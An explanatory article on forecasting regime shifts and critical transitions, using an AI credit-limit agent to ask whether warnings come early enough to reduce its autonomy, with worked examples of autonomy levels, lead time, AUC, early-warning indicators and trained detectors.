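# Can regime shifts be forecast early enough to tighten AI autonomy in advance?

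## What does tightening AI autonomy in advance require?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as approving a payment or changing a customer's record, as well as to answer questions. Developers train and test agents on past data, so if the world changes abruptly, the test results may be a poor guide to how the agent will perform. One proposed safeguard is to cut back in advance what the agent may do without human approval. This requires a forecast early enough for people to act on.

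A lender might use an AI agent to set credit card limits. The agent reads each customer's income, debts and payment record, estimates the chance of default, and raises or lowers the limit without employee involvement. Its developers trained it on records from eight years of steady growth and low unemployment, and found its estimates accurate when they tested it on other records from the same years. In a downturn, employers lay people off and customers who always paid begin to miss payments, but the agent keeps raising limits as before.

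Real lenders already work like this imaginary one. More than 100 banks and credit unions use the AI models of Upstart, a US lending marketplace. Upstart (2026) reports that over 90 percent of its loans are fully automated, with "no human intervention by Upstart".

### Why a good test record may not last

A test on records held back from training shows how well a model handles cases like those it learned from. The lending agent has learned how default rates vary with debt and income, and the test confirms that this relationship held in the calm years. Old records cannot show whether it will continue to hold, because that depends on what borrowers, employers and governments do next.

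The link between unemployment and car loan defaults shows how far such a relation can move. Fritsch and Prescott (2026), in *Macroeconomic Parameter Instability in Auto Loan Loss Models*, followed about 296,000 US loans between 2000 and 2025 and re-estimated their default model with each new half-year of data. In the data up to 2006, a rise of one percentage point in unemployment raised the relative risk of default by about 16 percent. The estimate fell to just under 10 percent after the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and to about 3 percent after 2020, and it has stayed near that level since. Government payments to households and lenders' willingness to postpone instalments explain only part of the decline after 2020, because it remained when Fritsch and Prescott added a separate term for the pandemic years, and loans with postponed instalments did not account for the forecast errors.

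They also gave the December 2019 version of the model the unemployment and house prices that actually followed, and it still overstated defaults over the next two years by about 25 percent. A lender relying on the model would therefore have turned away people who would have paid, even if it had forecast both perfectly. Forecasting a change in conditions is a separate task from forecasting how a model will err under the new conditions.

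Statistical relations can also change without a recession. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, studied subprime mortgages that lenders issued between 1997 and 2006 and sold to investors. As lenders sold more of their loans, they had a growing incentive to make loans that looked good on the reported characteristics, even when unreported facts pointed to a weaker borrower. As a result, borrowers with the same reported figures became riskier over time.

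None of this makes failure certain. *Predicting Consumer Default* (2019) tested a deep-learning model across the Great Recession and found that it still ranked borrowers by risk about as well as before, and that defaults at the worst point were only somewhat higher than it predicted. But a model can rank borrowers well and still misjudge how many will default. Paul Gu recalled on Upstart's podcast *Leaders in Lending* that between mid-2021 and mid-2022, borrowers of every type went from doing better than expected to almost all doing worse. An agent that sets limits is badly exposed to this kind of error, because its mistakes all go in the same direction at once and do not average out.

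### Regime shifts and critical transitions

A regime shift is an abrupt, lasting change in how a system behaves, so that relations that held before no longer hold. The weakened link between unemployment and car-loan default is one example. A critical transition is a regime shift that occurs because the system's stable state loses its stability at a threshold. The usual example is a shallow lake, which can absorb nutrients for years and stay clear, then turn murky with algae. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) point out in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* that reversing such a change typically requires pushing the driver, in this case the nutrient level, back well past the point at which the system tipped.

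Critical transitions are only one kind of regime shift, according to O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, although researchers often treat the two terms as synonyms. They note that a sudden jump in an outside driver, or a random shock, can also push a system into a new state. This matters for forecasting because the best-known early-warning signals are meant to detect critical slowing down, in which a system recovers ever more slowly from small disturbances as its stable state loses stability. A recession that begins because a pandemic closes shops within two weeks need not be preceded by such slowing.

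### A scale for autonomy

AI autonomy is how far an AI system may act without a person's involvement or approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats it as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. Even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each step. The paper also separates autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent can use. Requiring the lending agent to ask before raising a limit reduces its autonomy, while taking away its power to raise limits would reduce its agency. The paper's scale has five levels, each named for the role left to the user, and applies to the lender as follows.

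| Level | Role of the credit officer | How the work runs | Control the officer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The officer plans the work and sets each limit; the agent helps on request | Full control throughout |
| 2 | Collaborator | Officer and agent share out the cases and work in parallel | Can edit the agent's work or take it over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and carries out the work, and asks for advice along the way | Can pause the agent and request changes |
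| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and stops only at obstacles or at actions that need sign-off | Can approve or refuse |
| 5 | Observer | The agent sets every limit | Can read the log and use an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI agent. In the lender's case, the user must be a person, because a second model trained on data from the same calm years may well make the same error as the first.

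Tightening autonomy means moving the agent towards level 1, and each step requires staff. Suppose the agent changes 5,000 limits a day and an officer needs ten minutes to check one. Reviewing every change would occupy more than 100 officers, while reviewing only the 200 largest would occupy four or five. A lender that orders full review without enough staff will get approvals that nobody has thought about. Feng and colleagues call this rubber stamping and raise it as a danger at level 4.

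### Before, after or always

The lender can restrict the agent's autonomy in three ways. It imposes an anticipatory restriction before a shift begins, because it forecasts one. For example, it moves the agent from level 5 to level 4 in March because of a warning about the autumn. It imposes a reactive restriction after it detects the shift or the harm from it. A standing restriction is always in force and needs no forecast. An example is a rule that an officer must approve any limit above $10,000 before it takes effect.

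A lender that restricts AI autonomy reactively doesn't need a forecast, but it acts later. Lenders commonly count a loan as in default only when a payment is 90 days late, which is the main test that Fritsch and Prescott use. A lender that waits for defaults to rise can therefore be three months behind the first missed payments. Watching for payments 30 days late would shorten the delay, but the lender would also react to many borrowers who later catch up. A standing restriction avoids the delay, but the lender bears its drawbacks in every calm year as well.

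Upstart regularly recalibrates its models to the latest economic trend, but this is reactive, and it changes which loans the models approve and at what price, not how much they may do on their own. AI developers' safety frameworks do tie consequences to autonomy, but the thresholds that Feng and colleagues describe concern tasks a model can complete by itself, not forecasts about the world around it.

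### How much warning is enough

Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the shift it warns of. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), a paper on predicting tipping events, divides what must fit inside it into the time to reach a decision and the time before the resulting action starts to take effect. With an AI agent there is a further delay, because actions that it began under the old settings have still to run their course. An anticipatory restriction is therefore fully in place before the shift only if:

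**lead time > time to decide + time to put the limits in force + time for actions already under way to finish**

As an illustration, the lender's risk committee might need four hours to meet and decide, and engineers might then need two days to move the agent to level 4 and send its larger decisions to officers. Until then, the agent can still mail customers offers of higher limits, which the lender must honour for 30 days. The lender therefore needs a little over 32 days' warning. Six weeks is enough, but with only three weeks, customers can go on accepting the old offers for the first eleven days of the downturn.

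A less prepared lender might take two weeks to decide and three more to find and train officers, which brings the total to 65 days. Preparation does not shorten the 30 days for which offers stay open. That period is shorter only if the lender already makes shorter offers as a rule, which is a standing restriction. The total also leaves out money that customers have already borrowed. Tightening protects future decisions, but Upstart (2026) explains in a July notice that the performance of its existing loans depends largely on the risk it assumed when it made them.

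Ecologists face the same constraint. Reinette Biggs, Stephen Carpenter and William Brock used a model of a fishery to ask how late managers could act and still prevent a collapse. According to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Turning back from the brink* (2010), the warning indicators rose sharply only once the shift had started. That was soon enough where managers could cut fishing at once, but usually too late where they had to restore shoreline habitat. A lender can switch on an approval rule quickly, like a cut in fishing, but building up a staff of credit officers is slow, like restoring habitat. Fishery managers could also act on the cause of the collapse, whereas a lender can only limit its exposure to a recession.

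Lead time is also hard to know beforehand. Early-warning signals indicate that a system is approaching instability, not when it will tip, as Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes stress. Lead time isn't fixed for a given system either. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) models a slow system that drives a faster one. When the slow system tips and makes the fast one tip too, warnings for the fast one typically appear only on the timescale of the slow system's tipping, not over the much longer period in which pressure was building. If credit markets were the fast system and the wider economy the slow one, a lender could have only weeks of warning after years of gradual strain.

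### How to score a warning

The false alarm rate is the share of periods without a following shift in which the alarm sounds. For example, the lender might have recorded an indicator of economic stress over six quarters. A downturn followed the two quarters with readings of 8 and 5, but not the four with readings of 6, 4, 3 and 2. If the alarm sounds at 7 or above, it catches one of the two downturns and never sounds falsely. If it sounds at 5 or above, it catches both downturns but also sounds in one of the four quarters without a following downturn, so the false alarm rate is 25 percent. This is different from the share of alarms that were false, which is one in three.

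Since the result depends on where the lender sets the alarm, researchers also want a score for the indicator itself. The AUC, or "area under the curve", is the chance that an indicator ranks a random case that shifted above a random case that did not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The example has eight pairs of one shifted case and one calm case. The reading of 8 is higher than all four calm readings and the reading of 5 is higher than three of them, so the AUC is 7/8, or about 0.88. The curve plots shifts caught against false alarms at every possible alarm level. The method comes from the analysis of radar signals in the Second World War, according to *Evaluating EWIs with the AUC* (2014), a note on early warning indicators (EWIs) from the Bank for International Settlements.

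A high AUC shows only that cases are ranked well, so a change that hits everyone can barely affect it. *Credit Scores* (2024) reports the Gini coefficient of the standard US credit score, another measure of ranking that converts directly to AUC. Converted to AUC, it was above 0.85 until early 2011, dipped to about 0.845 in the aftermath of the Great Recession and recovered to 0.86. These changes were tiny compared with the losses lenders had suffered. The AUC also doesn't account for lead time unless the evaluator fixes in advance how early a warning must come. *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), another BIS publication, therefore adds requirements for timing and for the stability of the signal.

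### Three separate questions

Whether there is a warning signal depends on the system and the kind of shift, and an external shock may come without one. Upstart has a strong commercial reason to look for such a signal, but it states that it cannot accurately forecast economic conditions.

Tightening AI autonomy in advance requires a warning signal that can be measured in time. Upstart publishes a monthly index of how much the economy is raising defaults on the company's loans, where 1.25 means 25 percent more defaults than the long-run average. It first reported 1.42 for March 2026, then revised the figure to 1.37 within about a month. An alarm set at 1.40 would have been triggered by the first figure but not by the revised one.

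Tightening AI autonomy in advance requires deciding whether a signal justifies acting. In the summer of 2025, Upstart's model picked up signs of economic stress and approved fewer loans, but the signs then faded. American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reports that the share of applications that became loans fell from 23.9 to 20.6 percent, quarterly lending came to $2.9 billion where analysts had expected $3.3 billion, and the stock dropped 14.8 percent. Dave Girouard, the chief executive, conceded that the model had overreacted but preferred it to one that underreacts, "because it did revert". Whether he was right depends on what the refused loans would have earned, what a missed downturn would have cost, and how often the model raises false alarms.

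## Why do some systems recover more slowly before they shift?

A shallow lake stays clear partly because of the plants on its bed. They hold the mud in place and use nutrients that algae would otherwise feed on, so the water clears within days of a storm. If farms upstream add more fertiliser each year, algae spread further after every storm and shade the plants for longer, and the water takes weeks to clear. Eventually the plants no longer grow back between storms, and the water stays murky. Shortly before that point, the lake may still look normal on a calm day, but it recovers from disturbances far more slowly than it used to.

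The usual picture is a ball in a basin. The ball's position represents the state of the lake, and the basin's slope represents the forces that pull it back. The ball moves as if through syrup, so it returns to the bottom without overshooting. In a steep basin, it returns quickly after a push. As conditions worsen, the basin flattens and the ball takes longer to return, so the next push often comes before it is back.

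Slower recovery changes the measurements in two ways. Less of each disturbance fades between readings, so successive readings become more alike and the lag-1 autocorrelation rises. Disturbances also accumulate, so the readings spread more widely around their average and the variance rises. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) simulated a harvested population far from its threshold and then close to it. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) rose from 0.016 to 0.091, and the correlation between successive states rose from 0.76 to 0.90.

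Physicists first described critical slowing down in magnets near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism, as Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recount. In 1984 the ecologist Wissel applied the idea to populations and ecosystems, and proposed extrapolating recovery times to locate a threshold in advance. Evidence from real records came in 2008, when Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues, in *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, found rising autocorrelation before eight abrupt changes in the ancient climate. A year later, Scheffer and colleagues argued that lakes, climates, brains and financial markets might share the same signals, because very different systems follow similar mathematics near a threshold. The method needs only a record of past fluctuations, so it would appeal to a lender without a reliable model of the next recession.

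### The mathematics of a flattening basin

The standard equation for such a threshold is the saddle-node form, which Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, write as:

**dX = −(X² + λ)dt + σdW**

X is the state of the system. Over a short time dt, it changes by a predictable amount, −(X² + λ)dt, plus a random shock, σdW, where σ sets the size of the shocks. The number λ stands for outside conditions, such as the nutrient level, and rises slowly from below zero towards the threshold at λ = 0.

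Without shocks, X stays constant when X² + λ = 0. While λ is negative, this happens at two points, √|λ| and −√|λ|, where |λ| is λ without its minus sign. The upper point is the bottom of the basin, because the predictable change is negative when X is a little above it and positive when X is a little below it. The lower point is the rim, and a system that falls past it keeps falling. As λ rises, the bottom and the rim approach each other. At λ = 0 they meet and the basin disappears.

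To find the speed of recovery, let y be the distance from the bottom, so that X = √|λ| + y. The predictable change then becomes −(2√|λ|·y + y²)dt. For a small disturbance y² is negligible, which leaves −2√|λ|·y·dt. The pull towards the bottom is therefore proportional to the distance from it, and the recovery rate is:

**α = 2√|λ|**

A disturbance shrinks to a fraction e^(−α) of its size in each unit of time. Between measurements taken Δ apart, it shrinks to a fraction e^(−αΔ), and this fraction is the lag-1 autocorrelation.

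Shocks add σ² to the variance per unit of time, while recovery removes 2α times the current variance. The variance settles where the two are equal, at σ²/(2α). Both results treat λ as fixed, so they hold only while conditions change much more slowly than the system recovers.

With one measurement per unit of time (Δ = 1), the formulas give:

| λ | Distance covered from −1 to the threshold | Recovery rate α | Autocorrelation | Variance |
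|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 2 | 0.14 | 0.25σ² |
| −0.25 | 75% | 1 | 0.37 | 0.5σ² |
| −0.01 | 99% | 0.2 | 0.82 | 2.5σ² |

Three quarters of the way to the threshold, the variance has only doubled. It then grows fivefold over most of the last quarter. Scheffer and colleagues say that slowing down typically starts far from the threshold, which is consistent with the formula, but the early rise in variance is gentle and easy to miss in noisy data.

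The variance can also double while the system stays as stable as before. If the shocks grow by about 41 percent, σ² doubles and so does the variance. The autocorrelation doesn't depend on σ, which is a good reason to track it alongside the variance.

### How much data the signal needs

An autocorrelation φ measured from n observations has a standard error of roughly √((1 − φ²)/n). *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023), a study of the ocean currents that carry warm water north, uses this approximation. For the difference between 0.14 and 0.37 to be twice its standard error, each of two separate windows of data must hold roughly 140 observations.

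Even then, the test would miss the change about half the time, because sampling error is as likely to shrink the measured difference as to enlarge it. The Atlantic study uses a stricter test that adds the standard errors of the two windows, which would require about 270 observations per window here. The doubling of the variance is easier to detect, requiring roughly 50 observations per window, but an analyst must then rule out larger shocks as the cause.

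A lender with a monthly index of economic stress would need almost twelve years of data to get 140 observations, and the comparison needs two such windows. The imaginary lender in the previous section trained its agent on only eight years of records.

Measuring more often shortens the time each window needs, up to a point. With ten measurements per unit of time, each window needs about 280 observations, which take 28 units of time to collect instead of 140. Under the same approximation, even continuous measurement would take about 24 units, because the analyst must wait for enough disturbances to arrive and fade. Daily readings of a process that takes months to recover therefore contain much less information than the same number of independent readings.

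### From a record to a trend

In *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) demonstrate the usual procedure on simulated vegetation. Grazing pressure rises over 1,000 time steps, and the vegetation collapses at about step 970. They keep only the data from before the collapse and check that the observations are evenly spaced. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) warns that filling gaps by interpolation adds artificial autocorrelation.

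The analyst next removes slow trends, usually by subtracting a smoothed curve from the data. Otherwise a steady decline in the vegetation would make neighbouring readings alike even if recovery had not slowed. If the curve follows the data too closely, it will also remove the slow fluctuations that indicate slower recovery.

The analyst then calculates the autocorrelation or variance within a window, moves the window forward and repeats the calculation. In the vegetation example, the window covers 485 points, half the record. An expanding window instead keeps all earlier data and adds each new observation. Its estimates are less noisy than those from a short rolling window, but old data from the stable period dilute any recent change.

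In theory, analysts would measure the rise in variance or autocorrelation across many copies of the same system. They usually have only one record, so they average over time instead. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* points out that this calculation assumes the system hardly changes within a time window, even though the analyst is looking for evidence that it is changing.

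Kendall's τ measures how consistently the indicator rises. It compares every pair of values, subtracts the number of pairs that fall from the number that rise, and divides by the total number of pairs. τ ranges from −1, when the indicator always falls, to 1, when it always rises. For example, five successive windows might give autocorrelations of 0.14, 0.21, 0.18, 0.29 and 0.37. Nine of the ten pairs rise and one falls, so τ is 0.8. In the vegetation example, the autocorrelation after detrending had a τ of 0.94.

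A high τ may still be due to chance. Overlapping windows share most of their data, so one unusual stretch can produce a long, smooth rise. In *Practical guide to using Kendall's τ*, Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2022) simulated 400 records of a harvested population under constant conditions. A τ that was higher than 90 percent of the results with windows of 5 percent of the record was higher than only 60 percent with windows of half the record. Both Dakos studies use windows of half the record.

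Chen and colleagues also simulated populations in which harvest pressure rose a quarter of the way to the threshold. With 2,000 observations, most values of τ were positive, as they should be, but with 200 they were spread almost evenly around zero, as they would be if the pressure were constant.

The last step is therefore a significance test. The analyst generates many artificial records that resemble the real one but have no built-in loss of stability, analyzes them using the same windows, and counts how often they produce a τ at least as high. Dakos and colleagues (2008) generated 1,000 for each of their climate records, in three different ways. The record of the end of the Earth's ice-free climate 34 million years ago had a τ of 0.83, which was very unlikely to arise by chance. The record of North Africa's change from savanna to desert about 5,000 years ago had a τ of 0.59, but it had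 few data points, almost a century apart, and chance could easily explain the result.

The researchers concluded that about half of the eight trends might be accidental, although the probability of finding the whole set by chance was only about 0.003. They also knew when each shift had happened and ended the record just before it. A forecaster has to repeat the test as new data arrive, which makes a false alarm more likely.

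### Skewness, flickering and spatial patterns

Some indicators, such as skewness, don't rely on slower recovery. Skewness measures how lopsided the system's readings are. Near a threshold, the rim of the basin is close on one side only, and the slope on that side is gentler. The system spends more time there, which makes its readings lopsided. Skewness rises or falls depending on whether the new state lies above or below the old one. In the vegetation example it fell, as expected, but irregularly, with a τ of only −0.48.

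Flickering occurs when shocks are strong enough to push the system back and forth between two stable states before it settles in the new one. A lake might turn murky for a month, clear, and turn murky again. Flickering is stronger evidence than a rise in variance because it shows that the second state already exists. But by then the system has entered the new state at least once.

Variance alone is a poor way to recognise flickering. In *Echoes Before Collapse*, Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025) simulated six systems. Some runs of each system had real flickering, while others had only a temporary increase in the size of the shocks. In most of the systems, variance distinguished the two kinds of run with an AUC of about 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

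Maps can help where long records are missing, because one map contains many measurements. Scheffer and colleagues describe how neighbouring parts of a system tend to become more alike as a threshold approaches. In models of dry regions, vegetation changes from a maze-like pattern to separate spots before it disappears. Other landscapes show different patterns, so the observer needs to know what kind of system the map shows. A lender might check whether default rates in different regions have started to move together, but would first have to establish that this happened before earlier downturns.

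### Why a rising indicator gives no date

The same autocorrelation can occur at different distances from the threshold. In the table, 0.82 belongs to a system 99 percent of the way there, but if someone measured that system ten times as often, the autocorrelation would already be 0.82 at the start, when λ = −1. Measurement errors also lower the figure. *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down* describes a simulated collapse of Atlantic currents in which a related indicator passed its theoretical critical value before the collapse, so a warning based on its absolute level would have come too early. Analysts therefore look at an indicator's trend instead of its absolute level.

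The trend suggests a way to calculate when the system will reach the threshold. If conditions worsen at a steady pace, the square of the recovery rate, α² = 4|λ|, falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the threshold. For example, if λ is −1 in year 0 and −0.25 in year 75, α² falls from 4 to 1, and the line reaches zero in year 100.

But the analyst has to estimate α from data. With 140 monthly observations around year 75, an autocorrelation estimate that is off by one standard error moves the predicted date to about year 90 or year 122, even if the estimate for year 0 is perfect. That range of about three decades is too wide for a lender that needs 32 days' warning.

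The straight line also depends on conditions worsening at a constant pace. Researchers often cannot measure the underlying driver in real systems, so they measure the trend against time and assume that the driver changes steadily, as *Assessing and comparing early warning signal performance in spatially-structured systems* explains. *From trends to optimized forecasts* shows how the extrapolation fails if the driver speeds up or reverses, or if a different part of the system becomes the least stable. The saddle-node form may also be accurate only very close to the threshold.

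Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, tested a method that fits the expected acceleration in variance to estimate where the threshold lies. In 100 simulated runs of one system, the method detected every approaching threshold in advance. But the estimated location varied considerably, and estimates made at the earliest alarms put the threshold much too close. Even a perfect estimate would give only the level of the driver at which the system shifts. Predicting the date would also require a forecast of how fast the driver will move.

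Shocks can also tip the system before it reaches the threshold. In the saddle-node form, the distance from the bottom of the basin to the rim is 2√|λ|. With σ = 0.1, this is 40 standard deviations at λ = −1 and 14 at λ = −0.25, but only just over one at λ = −0.01. Ordinary shocks would probably push the system over the rim before λ reached −0.01, and a trend in the indicator can't show which shock will do so.

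Finally, an indicator describes the past. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* calculates its indicators over 50-year windows and assigns each value to the middle of its window, so the value from data up to 2020 is dated 1995. It reports that the indicators left their normal range around 1970, but calculating that value required data up to about 1995, 25 years later. A shorter window would reduce the delay but make the estimate less precise.

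## Which shifts come without that warning, and can trained detectors catch them?

A system recovers from disturbances more slowly when its basin flattens. But it can also leave a basin that has kept its shape, and the record beforehand may then look normal. *Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (Chekroun and Lucarini, 2026) sorts abrupt shifts by cause. The main causes are crossing a threshold, random noise, conditions that change too fast, and an outside shock. In a fifth type, which closely resembles shifts caused by noise or shock, a disturbance moves the system into another basin while conditions barely change.

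### Threshold, noise, speed and shock

Forecasters should expect slowing down before a threshold, because the recovery rate has to fall to zero on the way.

Noise can carry a system over the rim of its basin while conditions stay the same. In the saddle-node form with λ fixed at −1, the basin never changes, and small disturbances always fade at a rate of 2. The standard approximation for such escapes gives an average wait of about 5,000 units of time if σ is 0.6, but only about 200 if σ is 0.8. Recovery does not slow beforehand, because the escape comes from an unusual run of shocks in one direction. According to *From trends to optimized forecasts*, a forecaster can at best estimate the chance of a shift within a given period. One study it reviews used a simple model of the Atlantic currents to estimate a 15 percent chance of a partial collapse within 100 years.

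Conditions can also change too fast for the system to follow. Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, use a simple example, which without its noise term is:

**dx/dt = (x + λ)² − 1**

The bottom of the basin is at x = −λ − 1 and the rim is at x = −λ + 1. As λ rises, both move down but stay 2 apart. At any fixed λ, small disturbances fade at a rate of 2.

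If λ rises at a steady speed r, the system must move down at the same speed to keep up, which it does only where (x + λ)² − 1 = −r. At r = 0.75, this point is half a unit above the bottom, a quarter of the way to the rim. When r is above 1, there is no such point, and the rim overtakes the system if the change lasts long enough. Sevinchan and colleagues raised λ by 3 in every test. The system tipped when the rise was fast, but not when it was half as fast.

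The basin was equally steep at every value of λ, so there was no gradual loss of stability to detect. Recovery weakens only once the fast change is under way, while the system trails behind the bottom of the basin.

Soil may behave like this. Microbes give off heat as they break down carbon, and they work faster in warmer soil. In one of the models that Sevinchan and colleagues use, the soil adjusts if the air warms slowly, but above a critical rate of warming it heats itself out of control. *From trends to optimized forecasts* points out that to warn of such a shift, forecasters need to know how fast conditions will change, not just the system's current state and trend.

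There is no reason to expect slowing down before an outside shock either, because the shock's cause lies outside the system the analyst measures. Slow recovery may still show that a smaller shock than usual would tip the system, which is a reason for caution but not a forecast of the shock.

Chekroun and Lucarini note that real events can combine these causes. A downturn might need both years of rising household debt and a sudden jump in interest rates, so a lender that sees no slowing down can rule out very little.

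### Four assumptions behind the standard method

Even before a threshold, the standard method works only under certain conditions, which researchers do not always state. *From trends to optimized forecasts* lists four, labeled H1 to H4.

H1 is that the system passes slowly through a threshold where a steady state loses its stability. This assumption fails if fast change causes the shift, or if the system's normal state is a cycle or a slow natural swing. Some thresholds, called Hopf bifurcations, start an oscillation. A model based on lag-1 autocorrelation alone cannot represent it, so the analyst has to track at least two variables, which takes more data. Even if H1 holds, serious effects may arrive long after the system has crossed the threshold.

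Under H2, shocks are small and independent of each other. If shocks come in runs, successive readings resemble each other even in a system that recovers quickly. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen found that such "red" noise produced higher autocorrelation than independent shocks at every distance from the threshold. Variance also rose more steeply under red noise but was harder to estimate, so the signal may be easier to detect when shocks are independent. If shocks become more persistent over the years, autocorrelation can rise without any loss of stability, but analysts can correct for this by modelling the noise separately. Large shocks also break H2 and can tip the system early, as the previous section showed.

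H3 requires enough good data, taken often enough. The previous section showed how many readings a test needs, but how analysts prepare the data also matters. Filling gaps, smoothing the readings and joining records from different instruments can each change the variance and the autocorrelation. For example, switching to a more accurate instrument reduces random error, so the measured autocorrelation rises even if the lake has not changed. Analysts can check for this by repeating the calculation on every defensible version of the data.

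H4 is that conditions worsen slowly and steadily, and that the system is close enough to the threshold for the simple equation to hold. The analyst also has to know which kind of threshold lies ahead, because the recovery rate falls linearly near a Hopf bifurcation, whereas its square falls linearly near a saddle-node bifurcation. Suppose the rate falls from 1 to 0.5 over 50 years as a system approaches a Hopf bifurcation. The shift is then another 50 years away, but an analyst who assumes the saddle-node form would expect it in about 17 years.

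It is often unclear how to check these assumptions in a real system, and *From trends to optimized forecasts* identifies no accepted way to calculate the probability that they hold. The error margins around a warning therefore do not include the chance that the method does not apply.

### How the wrong variable hides the signal

Analysts can miss a signal because they measure the wrong thing. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen treat the measured quantity as a mixture of two independent parts, one approaching a threshold and the other fluctuating steadily. A lender's default rate, for example, might combine growing strain across the country with ordinary ups and downs in local employment.

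The variances of independent parts add. In the saddle-node form, the variance of X doubles from 0.25σ² to 0.5σ² over the first three quarters of the distance to the threshold. If the unrelated part has a variance of 2.5σ², the total rises by only 9 percent, from 2.75σ² to 3σ². The table also shows the autocorrelation, assuming that the unrelated part has an autocorrelation of 0.5.

| Distance covered to the threshold | Variance of X | Variance of the mixture | Autocorrelation of X | Autocorrelation of the mixture |
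|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25σ² | 2.75σ² | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| 75% | 0.5σ² | 3σ² | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| 99% | 2.5σ² | 5σ² | 0.82 | 0.66 |

Detecting the doubling in X takes roughly 50 readings per window. By the same standard, detecting the 9 percent rise in the mixture takes about 3,400 readings, or about 280 years of monthly data.

The signal does appear in the mixture, but late. For X alone, an alarm set to sound when the variance is 50 percent above its starting level sounds 56 percent of the way to the threshold, compared with 98 percent for the mixture. If the approach to the threshold takes 100 years, the lead time shrinks from 44 years to just over two.

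The mixture also distorts estimates of the distance to the threshold. When the system is three quarters of the way there, an analyst who mistook the mixture for X would calculate that 84 percent of the distance remained. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen show that this error always makes the threshold seem further away than it is. They conclude that the absence of a clear signal is not evidence of safety.

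Whether a warning appears can also depend on which variable is recorded. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen found that in a system with inertia, the variance of position grows without limit near the threshold while the variance of speed stays constant, so an analyst who recorded only speed would see no warning.

Chekroun and Lucarini studied a climate model that can switch from Earth's present warm state to a frozen one. They argue that slow recovery shows up only in quantities that reflect the weakening part of the system. They also found that, as the switch approached, unusually cold years came to cluster more than unusually warm ones, with a looser limit on how severe they could be. But to look for such a sign, an analyst needs to know which way the system might shift.

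### Slowing down without a harmful shift

Slowing down can also precede a harmless change. A simple example is:

**dx/dt = μx − x²**

While μ is negative, x = 0 is stable and small disturbances fade at a rate of |μ|. As μ rises towards zero, recovery slows, as it does before a collapse. But once μ is positive, the new stable level is x = μ, which grows smoothly from zero. A predator that gradually gets better at catching the local prey can establish itself this way. Autocorrelation rises beforehand, but the predator's numbers then grow gradually from zero.

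A system may also slow down but never shift. The pressure on a lake may stop rising just short of the threshold, or farmers may cut fertiliser in time. A system can also cross its threshold briefly and return without shifting, which researchers call a safe overshoot. The danger in these cases was real, but a lender that tightened its rules would still have done so for a downturn that never came.

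Researchers can underestimate how often a warning signal appears and no shift follows, because they tend to study records that end in a shift. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) named this error in the title of their paper, *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*. A prosecutor commits the fallacy by arguing that a defendant who matches the evidence must be guilty because few innocent people would match it. But in a large city, many innocent people can match the evidence even if only a small share of them do.

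Suppose 20 of 1,000 lakes are about to shift. Autocorrelation rises in 16 of them, and also rises by chance in 147 of the other 980. A study of only the 20 lakes that shift would find the rise before 80 percent of the shifts. But of all 163 lakes where autocorrelation rises, only 16, or about 10 percent, go on to shift.

Selection can also create a warning signal where stability has not changed. Among many equally stable systems, a few will tip by chance after a long run of shocks in one direction. During such a run, readings move far from the average and each is close to the one before, so variance and autocorrelation rise. A researcher who studies only the systems that tipped will find apparent warnings in them.

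*From trends to optimized forecasts* requires tests to include systems that did not shift. Dakos and colleagues found rising autocorrelation in eight climate records, all of which ended in a shift. These records are evidence that slowing down can precede a shift, but they can't be used to estimate the false alarm rate.

### Detectors that learn from simulations

Machine learning may solve several of these problems. A trained detector can use any pattern that separates systems about to shift from the rest, including patterns that variance and autocorrelation miss. But it needs thousands of examples, and real shifts are too rare to provide that many, so researchers use simulated ones.

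Bury and colleagues (2021) took this approach in *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points*. As Sevinchan and colleagues describe it, the training data came from random pairs of equations. The developers kept the pairs that settled into a steady state, then changed one coefficient until the system reached a threshold. They trained a small neural network of about 23,000 adjustable parameters to sort records into those heading for one of three kinds of threshold and those heading for none. They hoped that very different systems look alike near a threshold, so that a network trained on random equations would also recognise when a real lake was nearing one.

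According to *From trends to optimized forecasts*, trained detectors can catch more shifts than the older indicators, with fewer false alarms, and may catch them earlier. However, they are still prone to false alarms on cases unlike their training data.

TipPFN, which Sevinchan and colleagues released in May 2026, is meant to cope better with unfamiliar systems. Its developers work at universities and at kausable, a German machine-learning company. It estimates how far a system is from its threshold, on a scale from 1 under stable starting conditions to 0 at the threshold. Users can also give it earlier episodes from the same system, with the distance marked at every step. It compares the new record with these examples without retraining, which is called in-context learning.

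To train TipPFN, its developers simulated about 270,000 random systems and turned them into 3.7 million exercises. In each system, a pair of equations either moved towards a threshold or stayed at its starting conditions, while 14 other variables responded to the pair. TipPFN was given a random selection of the variables and trained to estimate the distance to the threshold.

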